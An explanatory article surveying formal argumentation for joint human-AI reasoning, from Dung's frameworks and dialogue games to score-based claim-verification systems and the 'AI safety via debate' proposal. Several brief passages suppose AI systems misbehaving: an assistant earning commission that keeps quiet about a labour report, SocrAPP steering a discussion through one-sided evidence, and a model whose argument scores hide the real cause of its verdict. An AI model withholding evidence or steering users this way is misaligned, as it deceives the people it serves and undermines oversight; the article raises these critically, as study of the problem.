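People usually argue when they disagree about what a rule means or whether it applies. *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (Modgil, 2017) proposes that people and machines do the same, under formal rules for recording every argument and working out which ones stand. The machine would supply evidence and look further ahead, while people would supply values. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) develops the proposal for language models. Neither paper describes a finished system, but much of the theory already exists, and people have tried out parts of it.

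### Why people might reason better together

The proposal starts from a psychological theory that human reasoning evolved so that people could produce and judge arguments in conversation. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued for this theory in 2011 and again in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*. In Modgil's summary, listeners who believe everything are easy to manipulate, so they benefit from asking for reasons and looking for flaws in them. Speakers also benefit from having reasons ready, because careful listeners would otherwise ignore even true and useful information.

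On this view, a person thinking alone collects reasons for what she already believes and overlooks reasons against it, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Mercier and Sperber regard this as normal in someone preparing a case, and mostly harmless if somebody else looks for flaws. Their evidence includes experiments in which people favoured the option easiest to justify to others, and studies in which groups that discussed a problem did better than people working alone. They also note that teaching critical thinking has not worked very well, and would rather have people argue with those who disagree with them.

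The claim about evolution is open to doubt, because people also reason alone, with nobody to persuade, when they plan a route or work out why a car won't start. But Modgil's proposal depends only on the experiments, which a critic can accept while rejecting the evolutionary claim.

A more serious difficulty is that discussion helps only if the parties care more about the right answer than about winning. People who already agree can push each other towards more extreme views, as Modgil acknowledges in discussing groupthink and social media. The evidence also concerns people arguing with other people, and the benefits may not carry over to discussion with machines. A machine can produce plausible arguments faster than anyone can examine them, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

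### Arguments that attack and defend

The mathematics comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which studies how people argue and how computers could do the same. Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. Once that record exists, the content of the arguments plays no further part.

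Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that finds two beach holidays to suit a user's budget and tastes, one in Dubai and one in Miami. The user prefers Miami because Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai. This gives three arguments:

- A: book Dubai, because it suits her budget and tastes.
- B: book Miami, because it suits her budget and tastes.
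- C: Dubai has unethical labour practices, which counts against going there.

A and B attack each other, since she can take only one of the holidays. C attacks A, and nothing attacks C. (The paper's commentary swaps A and B at one point, but its dialogue ends with the Miami booking.)

Dung's theory decides which arguments stand by looking for sets of arguments that hold together:

- A set is conflict-free if none of its arguments attacks another.
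- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
- A preferred extension is a complete set that is not part of any larger one.

Suppose the user has not yet mentioned labour practices, so there are only A and B. The set containing only A is admissible, because A attacks its one attacker. The same goes for B. The empty set is complete, because it attacks nothing and so defends neither argument. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and there are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. A cautious user who accepts only arguments in the grounded extension would conclude nothing yet. She can see from the preferred extensions that she has two defensible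 choices.

Once C is added, every complete set contains it, because nothing attacks it. C attacks A, which is B's only attacker, so it rules out A and defends B. The only complete set is {B, C}, which is both the grounded extension and the only preferred one, so the argument for Miami is accepted. If the user then learned that the Amnesty report was about a different city, this would be a new argument attacking C, and Dubai and Miami would be tied again.

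Preferences can also break a tie, because in later versions of the theory an attack fails if its target is preferred to the attacker. The user would only have needed to say that she prefers Miami, since A's attack on B would then fail and B's attack on A would succeed. The assistant still asks why, and so learns a reason that it can apply to her next holiday.

### Building the framework move by move

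In a real conversation, nobody has the complete framework at the start. Each party has private beliefs, and the arguments arrive one at a time. The content of each assertion goes into a commitment store, a public record of what the parties have said. Either party can then build new arguments from its own beliefs and anything in the store. They can also ask for reasons, concede a point or take one back. A question adds nothing to the store because it doesn't assert anything.

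Every move after the first replies to an earlier one, so the dialogue forms a tree. A counterargument attacks the argument it answers. "Why?" attacks the claim it questions, because the person who made the claim must now give a reason. Giving that reason attacks the "why?". A move is winning if every attack on it is losing, and losing otherwise, so a move nobody has attacked is winning. A program can work back from the ends of the tree to determine whether the opening claim is winning.

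Here is how the status of the Miami proposal changes if the user makes it first:

| Latest move | Status of the Miami proposal |
|---|---|
| The user proposes Miami | Winning |
| The assistant proposes Dubai instead | Losing |
| The user objects to labour practices in Dubai | Winning |
| The assistant asks for evidence of this | Losing |
| The user cites Amnesty International | Winning |

After the fourth move, for example, the request for evidence is winning because nobody has answered it. That makes the objection to Dubai losing, the Dubai proposal winning and the Miami proposal losing.

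The tree can also branch, when a move gets more than one reply. If the assistant then replied to the opening proposal with a hurricane warning for Miami, the proposal would be losing again, no matter how well the user had answered the argument about Dubai. Modgil suggests using such calculations in schools, where software could show students who is ahead in a debate and which moves they would have to answer to change that.

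### What the guarantee covers

Modgil reports a soundness and completeness result for dialogues of this kind. A claim is winning exactly when it is the conclusion of a justified argument in the framework built from the whole commitment store. "Justified" means that the argument belongs to the grounded extension, or to whichever other kind of extension the dialogue's designers chose. Soundness means that every winning claim has such an argument, so nobody can win through clever timing, and completeness means that every claim with such an argument wins. Dung and others have shown that justified conclusions match those of several established logics for reasoning with exceptions. Two parties who follow the rules are therefore jointly carrying out a proof in such a logic.

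The result assumes that the participants play "logically perfectly", meaning that they make every permitted argument they could build from the store. Suppose the user has said that her passport expires on 1 May, and the assistant has said that the Dubai flight leaves on 3 May. The store contains the premises of an argument against Dubai, but if neither of them puts the two dates together, the case for Dubai can win the dialogue when it should lose.

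Even when the parties play perfectly, the result depends only on what they have said. If the user knows about a hurricane warning and doesn't mention it, the dialogue can still correctly establish that the store supports Miami. The store may also contain false statements, such as an outdated report on labour conditions. The guarantee therefore concerns the third of the four checks, whether each step follows. Dialogue helps with the first, whether the premises are true, only by letting anyone who doubts a premise ask for evidence.

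### Schemes and critical questions

To find relevant moves, the parties can use argument schemes, templates for common kinds of argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions that point to its possible weaknesses. Henselmans and colleagues used questions of this kind to test how well language models could defend their moral verdicts. The scheme for proposing an action goes roughly like this:

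Given circumstances S, do X, because X will achieve goal G and so promote value V.

In the argument for Dubai, S includes the user's budget and tastes, X is booking the Dubai hotel, G is going on holiday and V is pleasure. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that this scheme has sixteen critical questions, including whether S is true and whether X would damage some other value. The second question leads to the objection about labour practices. That objection uses a different scheme, argument from expert opinion, which has its own questions, and the answers can be arguments with further questions.

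Schemes show people where to look for mistakes and give programs slots to fill in. In a web prototype called Parmenides, designers used the action scheme to lay out policy proposals and asked citizens whether they accepted each assumption. But a list of sixteen questions doesn't show which one is worth asking, and a machine that asked them all about every argument would soon exhaust its user. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues therefore list strategy among the unsolved problems. In preliminary tests, they found that language models could usually identify an argument's scheme but confused similar ones, as human annotators do. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so this confusion is probably a smaller obstacle now.

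### Inquiry instead of persuasion

Most formal work on dialogue concerns persuasion, in which one party tries to make the other give in. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think this is the wrong model for joint reasoning and propose inquiry dialogues, in which the parties look for the right answer together. In an inquiry, unlike in persuasion, a party may attack its own arguments, and several parties can build one argument together. For example, if the assistant knows which company built a hotel and the user has read that this company withholds wages, they can combine what they know into an objection to the hotel that neither could make alone.

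Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter designed a formal system for this in 2009. It keeps a "question store" of premises that the parties still have to establish, as Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) explain in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*. In the hotel example, the store would list who built the hotel and whether that company pays its workers, and each party would supply the answer it knew. Black and Hunter proved their system sound and complete. They designed a second kind of inquiry, in which the parties jointly build the tree of arguments and counterarguments to decide whether an argument stands.

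In an inquiry, it is more reasonable to assume that the parties are honest and make every relevant move, because someone who wants the right answer has a motive to mention an awkward fact that they might hide if they wanted to win. But the rules cannot make anyone want the right answer. A holiday company's assistant might earn commission on Dubai and keep quiet about the labour report, and nothing in the commitment store would reveal this.

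In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) organised 192 debates on British politics between 13 computer science students and nine set-ups of three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). The debates followed Henry Prakken's rules for formal dialogue, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 readers compared excerpts and said which was more persuasive.

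Readers ranked the nine model set-ups in the top nine places. In the ranking by debates won, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. Readers had ranked the winning student only fifteenth, and the student they ranked last came tenth in debates won. Robinson and colleagues conclude that language models sound more persuasive than their logic warrants.

Their method leaves room for another explanation, as they partly acknowledge. Each model judged for itself whether it had lost, so the ranking would have favored stubborn debaters over models that readily accepted good objections, even though accepting a good objection is progress in an inquiry. The experiment also used models from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence of how today's models argue.

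### What people leave unsaid

People rarely state every premise, and a missing one can change the framework. In one of Modgil's examples, Paul argues that a newspaper shouldn't publish private information about a former politician, because the man is no longer a public figure and the information is not in the public interest. Trevor replies, "But he's a UN envoy," without stating the rule that connects this fact to the dispute. He might mean that an envoy is still a public figure, that the public has an interest in an envoy's private life, or that newspapers should publish such information in any case. A program can't record what Trevor is attacking until he specifies which he means, so Modgil proposes that the system prompt Paul to ask him.

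*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also deals with unstated premises, but uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument instead of Dung's. The software breaks the arguments in a collection of documents into parts, including the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. For example, someone might support protected bike lanes because streets with them have fewer injuries. The unstated rule is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. A sceptic could accept the injury figures but reject the rule, perhaps arguing that cautious cyclists choose those streets. A language model can propose these parts, but they enter the working argument only when a person accepts them. That person still has to judge whether the proposed rule is what the writer meant.

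Since 2020, Andreas Xydis and colleagues have developed provably sound and complete inquiry dialogues that allow for incomplete arguments. These dialogues don't cover arguments about preferences, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe supporting both kinds of argument together as a next step. The user in the holiday dialogue needs both, since she states a preference and leaves part of her argument unsaid.

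### Too many positions

Some of the calculations are also hard. A computer can find the grounded extension quickly by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, discarding the arguments those attack, and repeating this until nothing changes. But there can be many preferred extensions. Two arguments that attack each other, like those for Dubai and Miami, give two preferred extensions. A discussion with 20 independent ties like this has 2²⁰ preferred extensions, or just over a million.

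Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is believed to be even harder. This doesn't matter for a dialogue about a holiday, which a person can follow and a computer can solve immediately, but it could if a machine searched the web and brought back thousands of arguments. The grounded extension would still be easy to compute, but with 20 unresolved ties it might give the user almost no information.

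Generating the arguments is also a problem. In classical logic even a small set of statements can yield infinitely many arguments, and the standard theory assumes that all of them are present. It also assumes that somebody has checked each argument's premises for contradictions, but people often discover a contradiction only when an opponent points it out. Modgil and Marcello D'Agostino have developed a version of the theory for parties with limited time and computing power, in which pointing out a contradiction counts as a move in the dialogue.

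### When values stay in conflict

The proposal aims to bring human values into a machine's decisions. A machine could instead infer people's values by watching what they do, but Modgil objects that people don't always behave ethically and are often unsure what to think about new technology. When fertility treatment raised ethical questions in Britain, the government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry, which led to a law in 1990. Modgil wants people and machines to deliberate in a similar way.

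Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about abortion between a person and an imaginary program, SocrAPP. The person wants to make abortion illegal and, when asked why, appeals to the right to life. SocrAPP replies that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose. These two arguments attack each other, like those for Dubai and Miami. The person then says that the right to life takes precedence, which breaks the tie in favour of a ban. SocrAPP asks why it takes precedence, and the ban has no support until the person gives a reason.

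The formal model can handle this because it allows arguments about preferences. An argument that the right to life matters more attacks the other side's attack. But someone can argue that the right to choose matters more, and these two arguments also attack each other. If nobody offers a further reason, the tie remains. The model can show exactly where the parties disagree without settling the question.

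At this point Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues turn the conversation to consequences, and SocrAPP supplies studies. This may be useful to someone undecided, but a person who thinks that rights outweigh consequences has no reason to accept the change of subject. SocrAPP is supposed to explore the possible positions without persuading anyone. Yet the only studies it offers in the example link the right to choose with lower poverty, even though it was asked for evidence of both good and bad consequences. A machine can steer a discussion through its choice of evidence, even if all its moves follow the rules.

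Questioning can still help people make their values more precise. In another version, SocrAPP asks whether the person supports the death penalty. The person does, which contradicts the claim that all humans have a right to life. The person can then add an exception for people who have taken a life. This gives the machine a more accurate account of what the person believes, though it doesn't show that either view is right.

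### What happened when people used such systems

Pancho Tolchinsky, Modgil and others designed the application closest to real decisions, a system in which doctors discuss whether an organ is suitable for a patient. It is part of Carrel+, a Spanish system for managing transplants. One doctor might argue that a donor's lungs are unsuitable because the donor smoked, and another that tests show no lung disease. A mediating program shows the doctors which moves they can make and checks their arguments against guidelines and past cases. It then applies Dung's theory to find the winning argument. The designers found that general schemes, such as the one for proposing an action, gave doctors too little guidance, so they wrote more specific ones about the safety of medical treatment. This work shows that the theory can fit a specialised medical decision, but not that doctors using the system choose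 better.

Shaheen and colleagues built a web application for inquiry among medical experts and tried it with six final-year medical students in Barcelona. In groups of three, the students discussed a patient with a thyroid disorder, choosing each move from a menu with options such as "I diagnose" and "Can you justify". The menu had no option for simply disagreeing, so anyone who objected had to ask for a reason or give one. One student thought this would keep people from taking disagreement personally. But half the students found requests to justify a diagnosis aggressive, and half wanted a way to agree only in part. The trial included no machine participants, and because no conflicts arose, it didn't test how well the rules resolve them.

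An example from the same paper shows how a formal record can misrepresent the people in a discussion. Three specialists consider a patient's symptoms, and one recommends a blood test that another thinks unnecessary. The test comes off the list of agreed recommendations if the doubter formally asks for an explanation, but stays on it if the doubter only remarks that the test isn't needed. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the system depends on assertive participants. A junior doctor who is reluctant to challenge a senior one could be recorded as agreeing.

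*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) analysed conversations between 184 people and an AI assistant about whether an imaginary venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, the assistant gave an argument, and the participant rated it and picked one of three counterarguments. The system used these responses to estimate what the participant believed.

The paper's worked example starts with eight possible sets of beliefs, and the system assigns each a probability of 0.125. The assistant gives an argument that holds in only two of them, and the user reports a confidence of 0.6. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so the system adjusts this figure to 0.67. It splits the 0.67 equally between the two sets (0.335 each) and the remaining 0.33 equally among the other six (0.055 each). The system updates these probabilities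 again after the user's next argument.

This method predicted how participants would rank four views of the venue more accurately than earlier methods. An assistant could use such estimates to avoid repeating what the user already accepts, or to find where the two disagree. Tang and colleagues plan to use them to generate more persuasive arguments, which serves persuasion more than inquiry. They measured how accurately the system predicted users' views, but didn't test whether users reached better conclusions.

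Language models have since made it easier to turn ordinary text into arguments. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model draft the arguments and a separate program decide which ones to accept, in some versions by giving them numerical strengths. Suppose the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a disease and the drug treats it well. If a doctor adds that the drug is unsafe for this patient, the program recalculates and may withdraw the recommendation. The recommendation is therefore contestable. It also does well on the fourth check, because the program derives it from the arguments on the screen, although they don't show why the language model drafted them and not others.

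Vink and colleagues tested their software with four professionals, in consulting, product development, law and immunology. The participants distinguished between the role of a piece of evidence in an argument and how much weight it should have, which depended on its source and age, among other things. Dung's basic framework records only attacks between arguments, so designers have to add preferences or strengths to represent that weight.

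Vasileiou and colleagues say researchers still need to measure whether such systems save time once people have inspected and corrected the arguments, whether people can easily find and fix mistakes, and whether people and machines together make fewer errors than either alone. Answering the last question would take an experiment that uses problems to which the researchers know the right answer, and in which some people decide alone, some use an ordinary AI assistant, and some argue with an AI assistant under formal rules.

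## Language models whose arguments are weighed by a fixed formula

Several systems already have a language model draft arguments and a separate program weigh them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a model argue both sides of a claim and leave the verdict to a formula. Their argumentative language models work in three steps:

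1. The model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing one.
2. The model gives each argument a confidence score between 0 and 1, which becomes its starting strength.
3. A fixed formula combines the starting strengths into a final strength for the claim. If this is above 0.5, the program labels the claim true.

In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of its first two arguments. These graphs record support as well as attacks, whereas Dung's frameworks record only attacks and have no numbers.

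These systems aim to give explanations that people can rely on. The program computes the answer from the arguments shown on the screen, while a chain of thought may leave out what influenced a model's answer.

### The formula

The formula is called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporters of an argument into one number, s, and all its attackers into another, a. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

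1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Two supporters with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A side with no arguments counts as 0. The formula then adjusts the starting strength, v₀:

if s ≥ a: final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (s − a)

if a > s: final strength = v₀ − v₀ × (a − s)

An argument's score moves towards 1 if its support is stronger than the attack on it, and towards 0 if the attack is stronger. The gap between support and attack determines how much of the remaining distance the score covers.

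Suppose a claim starts with a strength of 0.5 and has a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an attacking argument of strength 0.6. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the program accepts it. A user then adds an objection of strength 0.5 to the supporting argument, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, below the attacking argument's 0.6. The claim's final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the program rejects it.

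### Accuracy on true and false claims

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, one required several steps of reasoning, and one came from medical exam questions. They used seven models on all three sets and the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims only. For comparison, they had the same models answer directly, answer after a chain of thought, and give their confidence that the claim was true.

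The argumentative method came in two versions. In one, every claim started at 0.5, so the arguments alone decided the verdict. In the other, the model also scored the claim itself, and the claim started at that score. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the OpenAI models, with one layer of arguments:

| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence in the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's score |
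|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

The last column supports Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that their method performs comparably with chain of thought, but using the model's confidence in the claim without any arguments worked almost as well. When the arguments alone determined the answer, accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower than with chain of thought.

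One of the paper's examples shows how much a claim's starting score can matter. The claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70, and it ends with a score of 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the program would have accepted it without any arguments.

### Challenging a verdict

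A user who disagrees with a verdict can change an argument's starting strength or add a new argument. Freedman and colleagues proved that with DF-QuAD such changes never move the claim's final strength in the wrong direction, a guarantee that users of ordinary chatbots don't have. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd, so an objection to an objection is pro. Strengthening or adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and strengthening or adding a con argument never raises it.

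The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size. If a claim already has a supporter of strength 1, for example, adding another makes no difference. A different formula, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of both properties.

In one of the paper's examples, the model Mixtral gave a strength of 0.9 to a fallacious argument against a claim and wrongly rejected the claim. A user who noticed the fallacy and lowered the strength to 0.5 would get the right verdict. But a user who lowered the strength of a sound argument would change the result just as easily, because the formula treats good and bad corrections the same way.

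*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a public web tool with a slider for each argument and buttons for adding new ones. It limits the graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users, but at the widest setting each argument has four supporters and four attackers, so two layers contain 72 arguments. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) looks at the weight of each attack or support, which users could also adjust.

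These corrections apply only to one case, so the model can repeat the mistake in the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, a system they tested on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds a general graph of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as the patient scoring below 50 for everyday functioning. For each patient, the program keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold.

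If a doctor corrects the general graph, the correction applies to every later patient who meets the condition. In a case study, a correction prompted by a single patient substantially improved the system's results. A mistaken correction would apply just as widely, so hospitals would need to control who can make corrections.

### Arguments from documents and from several models

A model that writes its own arguments can invent evidence. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses passages from retrieved documents as the arguments instead. A language model decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and which passages support or contradict each other. The claim and all the passages start with a score of 0.5.

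ArgRAG uses the quadratic energy formula. It adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E. The final strength is then

v₀ + (1 − v₀) × h(E) − v₀ × h(−E)

where h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. Because passages can affect each other in both directions, the program keeps updating the strengths until they settle.

In one example, two passages support a health claim and one contradicts it, and the program accepts the claim. A user then judges that one supporting study is poor and the contradicting study is good, and sets their starting strengths to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The supporting passages end with strengths of 0.09 and 0.5 and the contradicting passage with 0.89, so E is 0.09 + 0.5 − 0.89 = −0.3. The claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.083, or about 0.46, and the program now rejects it.

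With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, ArgRAG got 89.8% of health claims right, against 67.0% when the same model simply read the passages. But the model scored 83.8% with no documents, so reading the passages was a weak baseline. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) repeated the comparison in November 2026 with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three other collections of claims. ArgRAG scored 3 to 16 points lower than reading the passages on all three.

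*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from three small models into one graph and has GPT-4o mini score them. This method was more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone on two of the three claim sets that Freedman and colleagues had used, by 3.5 points and 1 point. But in this version GPT-4o mini also scored the claim itself, which raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. Much of the accuracy therefore came from a score that no argument explained, as in the original experiments.

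### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues also tested argumentative language models on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. With claims starting at 0.5, the method got about 65% right, compared with 74.4% when the model answered directly.

In a later version for debates, the model writes arguments from the point of view of each actual speaker, and a second model supplies the claim's starting probability. This version got 78.4% right, but the second model got 77.0% on its own. When the claim started at 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 74.8%.

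The formula did well in this experiment. A language model given the same arguments, scores and starting probability got only 75.1% right when it made the decision itself. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 0.8, they corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33, which suggests using them mainly when its confidence is lower.

Han and colleagues gained accuracy by giving up the fixed formula when working with documents. Their system scores each passage for credibility, and where two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The system then applies Dung's theory to determine which passages to accept, and a language model gives the final answer. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A model that only read the passages answered yes. In one news report, the headline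 described a burn, but the text attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. The system scored the text as more credible, and the model correctly answered no.

One version used this method only when at least one passage had lost. It scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than plain reading in all six comparisons. But no passage lost in 73% to 94% of the questions, so the theory added nothing there. And because a language model makes the final decision, the graph no longer determines the answer. Han and colleagues describe the gains from combining language models with formal argumentation as limited.

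### How much of the explanation is faithful

In the original method, anyone can repeat the arithmetic that produced the verdict, so the explanation faithfully shows how the scores led to it. But the explanation doesn't show why the model gave one argument a score of 0.8 and another 0.6.

This is a large gap because the scores largely determine the verdict. When a claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the formula picks the side with the higher score. A model that would have labelled the claim false without seeing any arguments might give the supporting argument a low score for that reason, and the graph would look the same as if the score reflected the argument's merits. Researchers could test for this with planted hints, as they do with chains of thought. If adding a statement that a professor believes the claim raised the supporting argument's score, the graph would be leaving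 out a cause of the verdict.

The meaning of a score, the second of the four checks, is also unclear. The model is prompted to give one number for both whether an argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A true but barely relevant argument could get the same score as a relevant but doubtful one. Scoring the two separately improved accuracy by 1.7 points in Han and colleagues' debate system.

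The wording of an argument also affects its score. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, had the model Qwen3-8B score several paraphrases of the same argument. The scores had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the worked example, the scores of the supporter and the attacker were only 0.2 apart, so rewording both could have changed the verdict.

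The same paper trains a model to give better scores. When the formula produces the wrong verdict, training passes the error back through the formula to the scorer, much as DeepProbLog passes errors back through the rule for addition. The system has a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims whose final value is between ⅓ and ⅔. On 750 claims divided equally among the three verdicts, Qwen3-8B got 63.5% right by answering directly and 58.5% by arguing with scores from an untrained scorer. With the best trained scorer, arguing got 67.7% right.

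However, training can change what the scores mean. The researchers had the scorers rate arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that order, the untrained model reached 0.88, while the trained scorer with the most accurate verdicts reached only 0.71. Another scorer, also trained to rank arguments correctly, reached 0.92, but its verdicts were right only 58.4% of the time. On a second set of claims, the two trained scorers were about equally accurate. Evidently, a scorer can learn numbers that produce good verdicts without measuring the strength of the arguments well. This resembles the reasoning shortcuts in which a network gets the right sums from the wrong digits.

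### Reasoning with people

Vasileiou and colleagues see these systems as a first step towards agents that reason "with humans rather than for them". People would supply the values and the machine would supply the evidence, as in Modgil's proposal. The machine would also work out how each change affected the conclusion. Every argument would link to the passage it came from, so that people could spot invented evidence. Besides medicine, Vasileiou and colleagues suggest using such agents in scientific peer review, where reviewers could question each step from a paper's evidence to its claims.

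In the drug recommendation example, the matching symptoms (A1) and the drug's effectiveness (A2) are separate arguments, and the doctor's safety warning (A3) attacks only A2. Whether A3 reverses the recommendation depends on the formula, which the example leaves open.

With DF-QuAD, the system would keep recommending a drug that could harm the patient, even if the doctor gave A3 the maximum strength of 1. Suppose A1 has a strength of 0.8, A2 has 0.9 and the recommendation starts at 0.5. The combined support of A1 and A2 is 0.98, which raises the recommendation to 0.99. Setting A3 to 1 reduces A2 to 0, but A1 alone still raises the recommendation to 0.9. DF-QuAD treats A1 and A2 as independent reasons, although the drug makes sense only if both hold.

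The doctor could instead use A3 to attack the recommendation directly. At full strength, A3 would lower the recommendation's score to 0.49, just low enough for the program to reject it. At a strength of 0.95, A3 would lower the score only to 0.515, and the program would not reject the recommendation. A formula that weighs reasons against each other is poorly suited to a reason that should settle the matter. Designers could merge A1 and A2 into one argument or let some objections override everything else, but they would have to foresee the problem.

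Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether such agents would save time and whether they would require more mental effort. People might trust an agent too much or become needlessly sceptical, especially if they can't tell which arguments rest on strong evidence and which are speculation. An agent could also produce arguments that sound professional but break the standards of the field.

### Evidence from users

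Experiments with people have lagged behind the software. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in 2024 and still listed them as future work in 2026. Ng and colleagues also left them for future work, and the paper on the web tool reports no user study. Vasileiou and colleagues cite healthcare research that found even the format of an explanation affected how well patients and doctors understood and trusted it.

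*Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work combining the two fields, describes experiments by Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) on how well formal argumentation matches the way people argue. In one, 64 people read part of a discussion and chose one of four arguments to continue it. In 67.3% of cases, they chose an argument that the theory counted as justified. In two experiments with less restricted discussions, participants did so no more often than chance would predict, and simple machine-learning models predicted their choices much better than the theory did. In a further study with 204 participants, a learned system was also better than the theory at recommending what to say next.

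These results make it risky to assume that users will find the theory's conclusions natural. They don't show that the theory is wrong about which arguments should be accepted, because they concern what people choose to say, and people may choose bad arguments.

The survey concludes that argumentation has yet to "demonstrate definitive advantages" in machine learning, and it calls the lack of user studies a crucial gap. It left out most work on language models, so its conclusion does not cover the systems described here. Their accuracy results are mixed, and their main promise is that people will find and correct their mistakes. One reason to test that promise is that, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-pricing experiments, people who could see how the model worked corrected its worst error less than people who could not.

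## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

Few researchers have tested argumentative language models on people, but several have tested a simpler method. Two systems defend opposite answers in ordinary text, and a person picks the winner without using a formula. These experiments are the best evidence on whether hearing both sides helps people check answers they couldn't work out themselves.

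### How a debate narrows the question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed these debates in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI. Developers would reward systems for winning, in the hope that honest answers win most often.

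Suppose a borrower wants to know whether her bank may raise her interest rate without notice, and her contract is 300 pages long. One system answers no, because clause 12 requires 30 days' notice. Its opponent answers yes, because schedule C exempts variable-rate loans from clause 12. The first system replies by quoting the opening sentence of schedule C, which limits the schedule to business loans. If the opponent has no answer, the borrower only has to read that sentence and know that hers is a personal loan. She is relying on the opponent to have raised any better objection found elsewhere in the contract.

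Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how far this can go. In a small version, a system claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It has to give a count for each half of the range, and its opponent picks the half that is wrong. The system then splits that half in the same way:

| Range | Claimed primes | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 4 |
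| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 to 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |

One more split forces the system to claim that 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can easily refute. Sixteen numbers take four splits, and a million take only about 20. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test a single number at the end. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

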